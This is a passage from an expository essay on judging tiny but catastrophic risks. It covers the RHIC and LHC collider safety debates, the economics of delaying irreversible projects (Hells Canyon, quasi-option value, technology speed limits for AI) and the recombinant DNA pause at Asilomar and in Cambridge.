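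Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, have struck the Moon for about 5 billion years. The reviewers estimated that this had caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei at energies they considered relevant. RHIC would cause about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei in ten years. If the two kinds of collision were equally likely to produce a dangerous strangelet, then for each such strangelet produced at RHIC, about 10¹⁷ would already have been produced on the Moon, which has not been destroyed.

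The comparison is weak because a cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so any strangelet it makes will probably be moving fast and may break up as it slows down, while two beams meeting head-on can leave a strangelet almost at rest. Gold may also behave differently from iron. The bound therefore depends on which collisions are a fair substitute for RHIC's and how many strangelets would survive on the Moon. The table gives the reviewers' more cautious survival estimates and the bounds for ten years of operation that Kent derived from their two versions.

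| Collisions on the Moon taken as equivalent | Surviving strangelets expected on the Moon for each one made at RHIC | Upper bound on risk, 1999 | Revised bound, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 5 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, lower energy | 5 × 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 10⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, RHIC energy | 0.1 | none | none |

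In 1999 the reviewers wrote that the cases in the second and third rows still left "a comfortable margin of error". Yet the third row's bound allows a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. (Kent's published article doubled this bound by mistake, and he corrected it in 2015.)

A short calculation suggests how they may have misread their own result. Suppose RHIC has a small probability *p* of producing a killer strangelet. In the iron-on-iron case at RHIC energy, the Moon should have suffered about 10,000*p* of them, and the chance that it would have survived is

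e<sup>−10,000*p*</sup>.

If disaster at RHIC were close to certain, the Moon's survival would be practically impossible, which sounds very reassuring. But if *p* is one in 10,000, the Moon survives with probability e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, so its existence is hardly evidence against a risk of that size. Someone who wanted 95 per cent confidence could exclude only risks above about three in 10,000. (The same arithmetic limits what repeated successful tests can show about a rare failure.)

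### Kent's criticism

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, multiplied the bounds by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The revised bound of 10⁻⁵ allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. In a separate analysis, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz had used the rate of exploding stars instead of the Moon. They reasoned that strangelets formed in space would drift into stars and destroy them, and obtained a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, which allows up to 120 expected deaths.

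These figures are upper bounds. The true risk could be zero, and Kent thought it was if current theory was correct. He asked whether the bounds were enough on their own, as the physicists had at first suggested. He was sure that no government would approve RHIC if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. De Rujula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But insurers and safety regulators routinely weigh a risk by the size of the loss, and it is difficult to see why the largest possible loss should be an exception.

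Dar and his colleagues also wrote that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and their bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per run adds up to 1 over that time, so it would no longer rule out the near-certain destruction of the Earth.

Kent derived an acceptable level of risk from a British standard for nuclear waste, which required work to continue until the annual risk of serious harm to a small exposed group fell below one in a million. If such an accident would typically kill about five people, the equivalent risk of killing all 6 billion people is roughly 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting future generations made his limit about ten million times stricter. He accepted that a full assessment should also count the benefits of research, including the small chance of a discovery that would save many lives. Such benefits might make a risk worth taking, but they would not make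 it negligible, as the public had been told it was.

Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, considered an "asteroid test". Under this test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. Kent objected that people do not normally accept a factory killing bystanders on the grounds that many more people die of natural causes. Kent's argument is stronger, since asteroids would be equally dangerous whether or not RHIC ran.

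In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000), Kent deliberately looked for gaps in both natural comparisons. For example, a strangelet that lasted a year could destroy the Earth if a collider made it here, but one formed in space would decay long before it reached a star. This gap would affect the argument from exploding stars, but not the theoretical case against strangelets.

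Busza and his colleagues revised their report in 2000. They improved the bounds by a factor of ten, removed the reassuring descriptions and said that they would not decide what level of risk was acceptable. They now relied on the theoretical arguments. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific correction, but he understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked for a new decision, and in April 2003 its website still sent readers to the original report.

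### When the safety argument may be wrong

Even a much smaller bound would not have settled the matter. A physicist's calculation of a one-in-a-billion risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it, and the chance of a mistake in that argument may be far greater than one in a billion.

Ord and colleagues wrote this down as an equation. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the safety argument is sound, with ¬*A* meaning that it is flawed. A catastrophe must happen in one of those two situations, so

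P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and ¬*A*).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of the second multiplied by the probability of the first given the second. Applying this to each term gives

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|¬*A*)P(¬*A*).

A safety report provides only P(*X*|*A*), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is 10⁻⁹, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of disaster. Then

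P(*X*) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. Lowering the reported figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

One in a thousand is probably not too pessimistic an estimate of the chance that an argument contains a flaw. One statistical model suggested that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. The argument by Dar, De Rujula and Heinz had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculated that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error.

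Mistakes can enter through the underlying theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating. The Castle Bravo nuclear test went wrong because of an error in the model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Checking only the arithmetic would miss the errors in Kelvin's estimate and the Castle Bravo model.

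The RHIC safety argument had a flaw that nobody noticed for five years, while the collider was running. It used the survival of the Earth and Moon as evidence that such disasters are rare. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so they would see a long and peaceful history even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using estimates of when planets form. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10⁻¹² per year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless.

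### Objections to the formula

When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument will usually raise the estimate, because the true risk could be only slightly lower but much higher. If the reported risk were, say, 40 per cent, doubt could lower the estimate as easily as raise it.

A second argument for safety can reduce the doubt. This is a reply to another objection, that the doubt can never disappear because no argument is certain. Suppose the second argument also has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the two fail independently. The chance that both are flawed is then one in a million. If disaster still has a one in a thousand chance when both are flawed, the possibility of error adds only 10⁻⁹ to the probability of disaster, compared with 10⁻⁶ with one argument.

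Nearly all of this gain depends on the two arguments being independent. A one in 10,000 chance that a single mistake ruins both would alone add 10⁻⁷. Kent had similarly argued that the comparisons with nature for RHIC used some of the same physics as the theoretical case, so one surprise could undermine both.

Critics also say that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a dropped pencil to cause a catastrophe, and that keeping hold of it seems just as likely to do so. The two imaginary risks cancel out. They also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that readers should accept reported risks at face value after all. In the example, the risk is still

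(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷,

a hundred times what the report claimed.

The formula's weak point is P(*X*|¬*A*), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and most flaws in a safety report would not change the actual danger. Someone who believes the danger is imaginary could set this probability at one in a billion, and the extra risk would almost vanish. Ord and his colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows what value to use. The formula shows that the risk estimate depends on a judgement about this value, which a physicist who reports only the first term makes without defending it.

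### The Large Hadron Collider

The argument resumed over CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started in 2008, this time about black holes rather than strangelets. In 1999 Busza and colleagues had called collisions with gravity strong enough to make black holes "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that under certain assumptions the LHC, then under construction, could make black holes.

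*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how CERN's reasoning changed. In its 2003 safety report, CERN said that any black holes would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, a process that theory predicts but nobody has observed. The next year, a pioneer of the theory questioned it. CERN then commissioned new work, and in 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published an argument that did not depend on evaporation.

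They first argued that several physical theories predict rapid evaporation. If black holes did not evaporate, they should still keep their electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival would be evidence of safety. In case that argument also failed, they calculated how fast a stable, neutral black hole would grow. In some cases, it would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last. In the faster cases, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, but astronomers observe stars of these very dense types that are much older than this process would allow. Ord and colleagues praised this layered approach because each argument covers some of the cases left open if the previous one fails.

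CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) also says that black holes should evaporate, and it concludes from the survival of astronomical bodies that the collisions posed no danger. Johnson's claim that CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation after 2004 goes too far, because CERN kept that argument and added others.

Ord and colleagues were still not satisfied. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With a population of 6.5 billion, the part of the risk that came from a flawed argument would have to stay below

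1,000 ÷ (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

"Probing the Improbable" argued that even if the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent for the risk to be acceptable. The paper said that nobody had justified so low a number and called for a further review that included people from outside physics, but the collider started without one.

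The Earth has survived the LHC, which is good evidence against a large danger but almost no evidence about whether the decision to run it was careful enough. If the risk had been one in a million, the planet would almost certainly have survived anyway.

### Who decided, and why the courts did not

CERN's member states govern it through a council, with one vote each. But the people who assessed the danger were close to the project. Johnson says that all five members of the 2008 safety group came from CERN's theory division, although Ellis and colleagues list one, Igor Tkachev, under a different affiliation. Mangano, a member of the group, had co-written the paper on which its conclusions about black holes depended. His co-author Giddings was expecting a visiting post at CERN.

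In 2010 John Ellis, another member of the group, told *Physics World* that such reviews had no scientific motivation and called them "a foregone conclusion". He meant that the cosmic-ray argument always gave the same answer, and he added that the public was entitled to see it demonstrated. He may well have been right about the physics. But if the reviewers knew the answer in advance, the review explained a decision and was unlikely to change it.

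Opponents therefore went to court. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), a federal court in Hawaii dismissed a suit to stop the LHC for lack of jurisdiction. CERN has immunity from legal process in Switzerland and France. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) reports that no lawsuit against the collider had reached a judgment on whether it was dangerous.

A court with jurisdiction would still have struggled to decide the case. Judges normally rely on independent experts, but CERN claimed that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research, and most of the others knew them or hoped to work with them. A judge would also have needed facts that the LHC itself might help to discover, such as whether tiny black holes evaporate or space has hidden dimensions. And a very low calculated risk could not have settled the case, for the reason Ord and his colleagues gave.

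Judges also can't rely on the usual cost-benefit analysis. In 1946 an American appeals court, considering a coal mine that might undermine a railway, wrote that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that rule would stop any experiment that someone could imagine causing a fatal accident. If a judge instead multiplies a tiny probability by an almost unlimited loss, the result depends almost entirely on the probability the judge picks.

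Johnson suggests that judges examine how the safety claim came about. They could ask whether the theory behind it is likely to be defective, whether the scientific work may be faulty, whether the people responsible were too trusting or neglected the danger, and whether they had reasons to favour one answer. A judge can investigate these questions without knowing how a black hole grows. CERN's changing arguments would be relevant. So would an accident in 2007, when a magnet unit for the LHC exploded in a test because its designers and four engineering reviews had missed a simple balance of forces. The accident is evidence of how much repeated review by insiders can miss, though it has no bearing on whether black holes are dangerous.

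Physicists could also divide the review between separate teams, as Kent recommends and as Ord and his colleagues do too, following the physicist Francesco Calogero. In Ord and his colleagues' version, a blue team makes an objective assessment while a red team tries to show that the danger is real, and each then criticises the other's work over several rounds. Kent's paper on strangelets is an example of what a red team can find. The arrangement gives some physicists the job of questioning the experiment's safety, which matters when nearly every expert wants it to run. But both teams learned the same physics, so they could still rely on the same mistaken theory.

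Kent also wanted people to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone calculated whether a particular machine met it, and he wanted experts with no stake in the result to be involved. He accepted that this would delay some experiments and perhaps prevent others. For RHIC, he suggested more theoretical research and perhaps a cautious series of preliminary experiments before full operation. He thought these steps could have considerably reduced the bounds on the risk.

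## The Hells Canyon dams and the value of waiting

Kent accepted that his stricter reviews would delay some experiments. Economists have studied when such a delay is worthwhile, and some of the early work came out of a plan to dam Hells Canyon. The canyon, on the Snake River between Oregon and Idaho, is the deepest gorge in North America, and the dam would have permanently flooded part of it. For years the argument was mostly about who should build the dam, until the Supreme Court told the regulator to consider whether it should be built at all.

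### A court asks whether to build at all

In March 1958, Pacific Northwest Power, a joint venture of four private companies, asked the Federal Power Commission for a licence to build a hydroelectric dam at High Mountain Sheep, just above the mouth of the Salmon River. Two years later, the Washington Public Power Supply System applied to build one about three miles downstream, as the appeals court recorded in *Washington Public Power Supply System v. Federal Power Commission*. The Commission could license only one. In 1962 the Secretary of the Interior, Stewart Udall, suggested that the federal government build the dam instead. The Commission chose the private companies in February 1964, and Udall challenged the decision in court.

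The main technical doubt concerned salmon. Adult fish can climb past a dam on fish ladders, but the young have to reach the sea through a slow reservoir and then the turbines. The Commission expected that "real damage may and probably will be done" to the fish, but granted the licence anyway. In a letter of November 1960, before Udall took office, the Interior Department had asked the Commission to wait. The department argued that power from a treaty with Canada would cover the region's needs for some years, and that engineers could use the time to find out whether fish could get past such dams.

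In *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to two to send the case back to the Commission. Justice Douglas wrote that the Commission had assumed that the project "must be built and that it must be built now". It had never found that building immediately was better than building later or not at all. Douglas told the Commission to consider future demand, other sources of power, and the value of wild rivers, fish and wildlife. The Court took no position on whether the project should be built.

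Justice Harlan dissented, writing that the Commission had 14,327 pages of testimony and exhibits and that no party now argued against building a dam. By then even Udall was ready to ask Congress for an immediate federal dam. Harlan had a fair point about judges overriding a specialist agency, and Douglas's evidence included a forecast that nuclear power might supply a third of the world's energy by 2000, when the actual share was under a tenth. But the main parties all wanted to build, so their agreement that there should be a dam was weak evidence that it was a good idea.

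The ruling only "temporarily prevented" the dam (Bailey, 2017). The Commission held new hearings, and this time it heard evidence on what the canyon was worth without a dam.

### What the canyon was worth

Much of that evidence came from John Krutilla, an economist at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, describes how Krutilla's views had changed. In a 1958 book, Krutilla and Otto Eckstein had compared plans for damming the canyon and treated its beauty as outside economics. By 1967 Krutilla was arguing that if people valued a wild canyon, losing it was a cost like any other.

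Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, compared the benefit of building a dam with the benefit of preserving the canyon. A dam's benefit is the money it saves compared with the next cheapest source of power. That saving would shrink, because the cost of power from thermal plants had been falling by about 4.5 per cent a year. The benefit of preservation would grow, because more people wanted to visit wild places each year and nobody could build another Hells Canyon.

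In a simplified form of their model, let *b* be the canyon's benefit in the first year, growing at rate *a*, and *B* the dam's benefit, shrinking at rate *r*. Economists discount later benefits at a rate *i*, because money available sooner can earn a return. The two present values are then

canyon = sum over years *t* of *b*(1 + *a*)<sup>*t*</sup> / (1 + *i*)<sup>*t*</sup>

dam = sum over years *t* of *B* / [(1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>(1 + *i*)<sup>*t*</sup>].

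With a discount rate of 9 per cent and their preferred assumptions, the dam was worth $13.8 million after its costs. Each dollar of canyon benefit in the first year was worth about $172 once they had added its future growth. The canyon therefore needed a first-year benefit of only

$13.8 million ÷ 172 ≈ $80,000

to match the dam. Krutilla and Cicchetti estimated the actual figure at $895,000, mostly from fishing and hunting. The usual method would have compared that $895,000 with an average benefit from the dam of $2.9 million a year, and favoured building.

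The eleven-fold margin depends heavily on the forecast of growth. In that forecast, visits grow by 10 per cent a year at first and the value of each visit by 5 per cent. With no growth, a dollar a year for ever is worth only 1 ÷ 0.09, or about $11, and the canyon would have needed benefits of about $1.24 million a year to justify preserving it. That is more than the estimate, so the dam would have been the better choice. Steady growth of about 2.5 per cent a year would have been enough to favour preservation. The falling cost of power mattered less. It roughly halved the dam's value, so leaving it out would have raised the threshold to about $160,000, still far below the estimate.

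The economists valued a day by the river at $5 and a day of big-game hunting at $25, which were educated guesses based on what people paid elsewhere. They left out some benefits of keeping the canyon, such as its rare geology and the option to decide later, because preservation already had the higher estimated value without them.

These figures therefore do not measure the value of waiting. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, used the same numbers in a model that treated future trends as known. They concluded that the dam should go ahead "immediately, if at all", because the canyon was becoming more valuable relative to the dam and postponement would only have made the dam a worse investment. They noted that people could reconsider a decision against building if, for example, energy costs stopped falling. Energy prices rose sharply the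 following year. A later government could have reversed only a decision against building, because it could not have restored a flooded canyon.

Congress settled the matter on 31 December 1975, when it made the canyon a national recreation area and barred the Commission from licensing dams there. It is hard to tell how much the economists influenced that vote, but the Court's ruling had clearly led to new evidence. Krutilla and Cicchetti suggested that they could raise these values at the hearings perhaps because the Commission wanted to comply with the ruling.

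### Quasi-option value

Two years later, Arrow and Fisher (1974) set out the theory of waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They showed that when a decision-maker does not know what a wild area will be worth but may find out, holding back from irreversible development has an extra value, called the quasi-option value. The French economist Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. He showed that people who replace an uncertain outcome with its average will take irreversible steps too readily.

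Suppose a project has a 60 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 120. The decision-maker can build now or wait one period, and a benefit received one period later is worth 0.9 times as much.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | (0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 120) | 12 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 | 54 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0.9 × 12 | 10.8 |

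Building now is worth 12, so a planner who looks only at the average will build. But if the truth will come out within one period, waiting is worth 54, because the planner builds only if the project is good. The quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to someone who waits:

54 − 10.8 = 43.2.

This is the expected loss the planner avoids, 0.4 × 120, multiplied by 0.9. The result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even a planner who cares only about the average outcome should wait.

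In practice, waiting may reveal a problem only some of the time. Let *d* be the probability that a bad project shows itself as bad during the delay. If nothing shows, the planner goes ahead. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × [60 − 48(1 − *d*)] = 10.8 + 43.2*d*.

This is more than 12 when *d* is greater than 1.2 ÷ 43.2, or about 2.8 per cent. So even a small chance of discovering the problem justifies the delay, as long as the discount is the only loss from waiting.

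### Waiting for a harm that shows late

Even 2.8 per cent may be too optimistic when harm is latent. If a harm takes twenty years to appear, a one-year pause will probably reveal nothing, and in the example pausing would be slightly worse than going ahead.

A longer pause might work, but its value depends on the discount rate. Suppose the truth is certain to come out after *n* periods and not before. Waiting is then worth 60 × 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which stays above 12 for up to 15 periods. At 20 periods it has fallen to about 7, so building is the better choice. If each period of delay reduces the value by 3 per cent instead of 10, waiting 20 periods is worth about 33. Two planners could therefore agree on every fact about the danger and still disagree about waiting, because one cares more about the distant future.

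A complete ban also limits what people can learn about a product's harms. With no new users to observe, they can learn only from laboratory work, similar products or people already exposed. The Pennsylvania official at the 1925 conference used this argument against halting sales of leaded petrol, though doctors could have gone on studying the garage workers who had already handled it. Without such research, a longer halt would have spared people some exposure, but doctors would have learned little more.

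A moratorium, an agreed halt until a stated time or condition, is therefore easier to justify when it comes with a plan for learning. Its supporters should be able to say what might be discovered, who will look for it and how likely they are to find it in time. The Interior Department nearly did this in its 1960 letter, where it identified the question about fish and promised that its own engineers would work on it.

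### The costs of delay

So far, the example has counted only the discount as a loss from waiting. If a delay also causes a loss of *c*, waiting for certain knowledge is worth 54 − *c*, which is better than building now while *c* is below 42. If the delay has only a 10 per cent chance of exposing a bad project, waiting is worth about 15 before this loss, and a loss of slightly more than 3 makes building now better.

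Some of these losses are also irreversible, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a useful drug. People still need electricity while a dam is under review, so the power that Hells Canyon did not supply had to come from elsewhere, probably from coal or nuclear plants. Fisher and colleagues included the cost of handling a nuclear plant's waste heat, but not the unknown cost of disposing of its radioactive waste. They therefore compared a permanent loss to the canyon with an alternative whose own permanent effects they had only partly counted.

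Greater uncertainty makes waiting more valuable only when people can expect to resolve some of it. In the example, suppose the possible gain rises to 180 and the possible loss to 240. Building now is still worth 12 on average. Waiting is worth 97.2, much more than before, if people will learn the truth, but still only 10.8 if they will learn nothing.

Sometimes both choices are irreversible. If a country is unsure how much damage a pollutant does, it can spend heavily on equipment to control it, but it can't recover the money if the pollutant turns out to be harmless. If the country waits, the pollutant builds up, and the damage may be permanent. The prospect of better information is then a reason both to delay the spending and to limit the pollution. Which reason is stronger depends on the size and likelihood of each loss and how fast the pollutant builds up.

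### Learning by doing

The planner also learns nothing by waiting if the only way to find out whether the project is good is to build part of it. Suppose that the planner can build a tenth of the project now, and that doing so reveals by the next period whether the project is good. The first tenth is worth 1.2 on average. If the project is good, the planner builds the other nine tenths a period later, and this option adds 0.9 × 0.6 × 90 = 48.6 to the expected value. The total is 49.8, far more than the 12 from building everything at once. Waiting without building anything does better only if it has more than a 90 per cent chance of exposing a bad project.

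In the bad case, the trial still does a tenth of the damage. A trial is also not always possible, since a tenth of a dam holds back no water and a small release of cane toads can become a large one. Latent harm makes a trial less valuable, and one that reveals nothing by the next period is worth only 10.9. The planner could then keep the trial small for longer. If the truth came out after ten periods, holding the project at a tenth until then would be worth about 20, which is still better than building it all at once.

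### Speed limits for technology

Economists have recently applied these ideas to AI, where calls to slow development depend partly on the hope of learning more in time. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models a technology that raises productivity in many industries but might turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger as time passes. The paper finds that society should usually adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement calls for slower adoption because it also increases the damage the technology could do.

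Their model covers only learning by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add learning by doing and allow for information that requires both. For example, a side effect might appear only after many people have used a product for a long time, as happened with leaded petrol.

In their model, a company chooses in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and a larger scale increases the benefit or the harm. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, because it keeps a large share of the gains or bears only some of the harm. It may also know things that the regulator does not.

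Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator sets a maximum scale, and the company may choose any scale up to it. The regulator sets the limit where it would stop if it ran the technology itself with the information it has. It can raise the limit faster after good news and hold it steady after bad news. In the example, the regulator would allow a tenth of the project at first and the rest only if the trial went well.

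Their first theorem is that no other policy of taxes, payments or limits guarantees society a better result across all the private information and appetites for risk that the model allows the company. If the company knows nothing extra, the regulator can do no better than choose the scale itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The limit prevents a company with private information from making things worse by going above it. If the company stays below the limit, it must have a good reason to hold back, such as bad news or the chance of bad news later. Society has more to lose than the company, so it benefits at least as much from the company's restraint. The regulator therefore doesn't need to push the company up to the limit or find out what it knows.

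The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep its word. A company may ignore a strict rule if it expects the regulator to abandon it later. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy among those with the best guarantee that the regulator never has reason to replace. Whatever has happened so far, no other policy would do at least as well in every case and better in some.

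These are strong results, but the guarantee covers only what the regulator does not know about the company. The regulator still needs a sound initial estimate of how likely the technology is to be bad. It must also know how large the benefits and harms would be and what it can expect to learn. If it expects a harm to appear within two years and the harm takes twenty, it will raise the limit too soon, and neither theorem protects against that mistake. The model also has only one company, so it leaves out competition between companies or countries, and it assumes that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them are questions for "democratic deliberation".

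## Recombinant DNA and mirror life: scientists halting their own work

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit needs a regulator to set it. Biologists had no such regulator in the early 1970s, when they learned to splice genes from one species into another. In 1974, some of them agreed to stop certain experiments until they understood the dangers better, and asked colleagues around the world to do the same. Fifty years later, another group of biologists asked for a halt to work on "mirror" bacteria, which nobody has yet made. The earlier group could test its fears with small experiments in sealed laboratories, but making a mirror bacterium is itself the step that people fear.

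### The 1974 letter

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms. Biologists usually put it into the well-studied bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copies the added DNA each time it divides. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to insert into these bacteria DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and settled in people's intestines, and he postponed the experiment.

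Within two years the technique had become easy enough for many laboratories to use. In a letter published in *Science* in July 1974, a US National Academy of Sciences committee led by Berg asked scientists to postpone experiments that would give bacteria toxin genes or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments with DNA from animal viruses. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most American medical research, to study the hazards and write guidelines. Some of the signers wanted to do these experiments themselves. As far as anyone knows, researchers everywhere kept to the pause.

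### Matching barriers to guesses

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers, with stronger barriers where the estimated risk was higher. They described four levels of barrier.

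| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Physical barriers | Bacteria and carrier DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from microbes that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary |
| Low | Combining DNA from species that do not normally exchange it | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes droplets | Ordinary, until safer ones exist |
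| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside | Much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could make a severely harmful organism | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste | Tested to show that they grow only in the laboratory |

Some experiments were too dangerous for any of these levels. Berg and colleagues wanted scientists to defer work with DNA from highly dangerous germs, with toxin genes, and with cultures of more than 10 litres whose products might be harmful.

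The people who set the levels were guessing, even though the levels look precise. They ranked DNA from mammals as riskier than DNA from cold-blooded animals because it seemed more likely to carry viruses that infect people. The statement admitted that estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". Scientists knew little about how laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, and molecular biologists did not usually do the research needed to find out.

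The most original idea at Asilomar was biological containment, which meant using bacteria too feeble to live outside the laboratory. The NIH guidelines of June 1976 turned this into a number. To reach the second of three grades, scientists had to show that no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the added DNA going outside laboratory conditions. A dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre. If someone spilled one millilitre, the expected number of survivors would be

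10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ = 10,

while a spill of 10 litres would leave about 100,000. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama built the first strain to reach this grade, and the NIH approved it at the end of 1976.

The guidelines kept the four levels of physical containment, now labelled P1 to P4, and prohibited some experiments. They also required the NIH to periodically review new findings on the hazards, a duty nobody had after the 1926 inquiry into leaded petrol.

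### The Cambridge board

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second-strictest containment level, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Opponents pointed out that the building was infested with ants, which could carry bacteria out of the laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings in the summer of 1976, and the city council asked for a halt to P3 and P4 work while a board of residents reviewed the research.

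Some people wanted the city manager to appoint supporters, opponents and a few neutral residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. He rejected this in his letter to the council, published by the City of Cambridge (1976), because he expected it to create antagonism. He instead appointed people with no side in the dispute. The members, none of whom was a molecular biologist, included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a nurse, a nun who worked in a hospital, a structural engineer, a doctor and a philosopher.

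The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. It held one session as a mock trial, with scientists arguing each side and the residents as the jury. In January 1977 it unanimously found that the work could go ahead safely under rules slightly stricter than those of the NIH. The next month everyone on the council, even Vellucci, voted to make almost all of the board's recommendations law. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported it, both told The Harvard Crimson they were impressed.

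The board did not change the NIH's scale of risks. Most of its additions concerned laboratory workers and nearby residents. Its rules required safety training and, as the National Library of Medicine notes, a representative of the laboratory technicians on each institution's biohazard committee. They also called for a community member on those committees and a city committee to oversee the work. Researchers had to test their bacteria for resistance to common antibiotics and, as far as they could, check whether the bacteria were surviving in laboratory workers' intestines. That check could supply some of the data that the scientists at Asilomar had said they lacked.

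The scientists had worked out which barriers might contain which organisms, which the residents could hardly have done. But the scientists had no authority to accept the remaining risk on behalf of the people of Cambridge. The board gave the council an informed basis for accepting that risk. It also gave the rules legal force over everyone in the city, while the NIH's guidelines bound only the institutions it funded.

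The board kept to questions of health and safety, so it never considered whether genetic engineering was a good idea. It also reported after Harvard had chosen its site and the NIH had written its guidelines. Still, unlike many public consultations, it could affect the outcome, because the research had stopped and the council could have kept it stopped.

### Testing the fears

For the feared accident to happen, the bacteria would have had to escape, survive in a person or animal, and either cause harm through the added DNA or pass it to something that could. Researchers could study each step separately.

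Laboratories mostly used a strain called K-12, which had lived in culture dishes since the 1920s. In 1975 British bacteriologists reported that K-12 died out within days when volunteers swallowed it. Specialists in gut bacteria met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 and concluded that adding DNA to K-12 would not make it capable of causing an epidemic. That year, biologists also discovered that animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot edit out. A random piece of animal DNA was therefore less likely to make a working protein in a bacterium than people at Asilomar had assumed.

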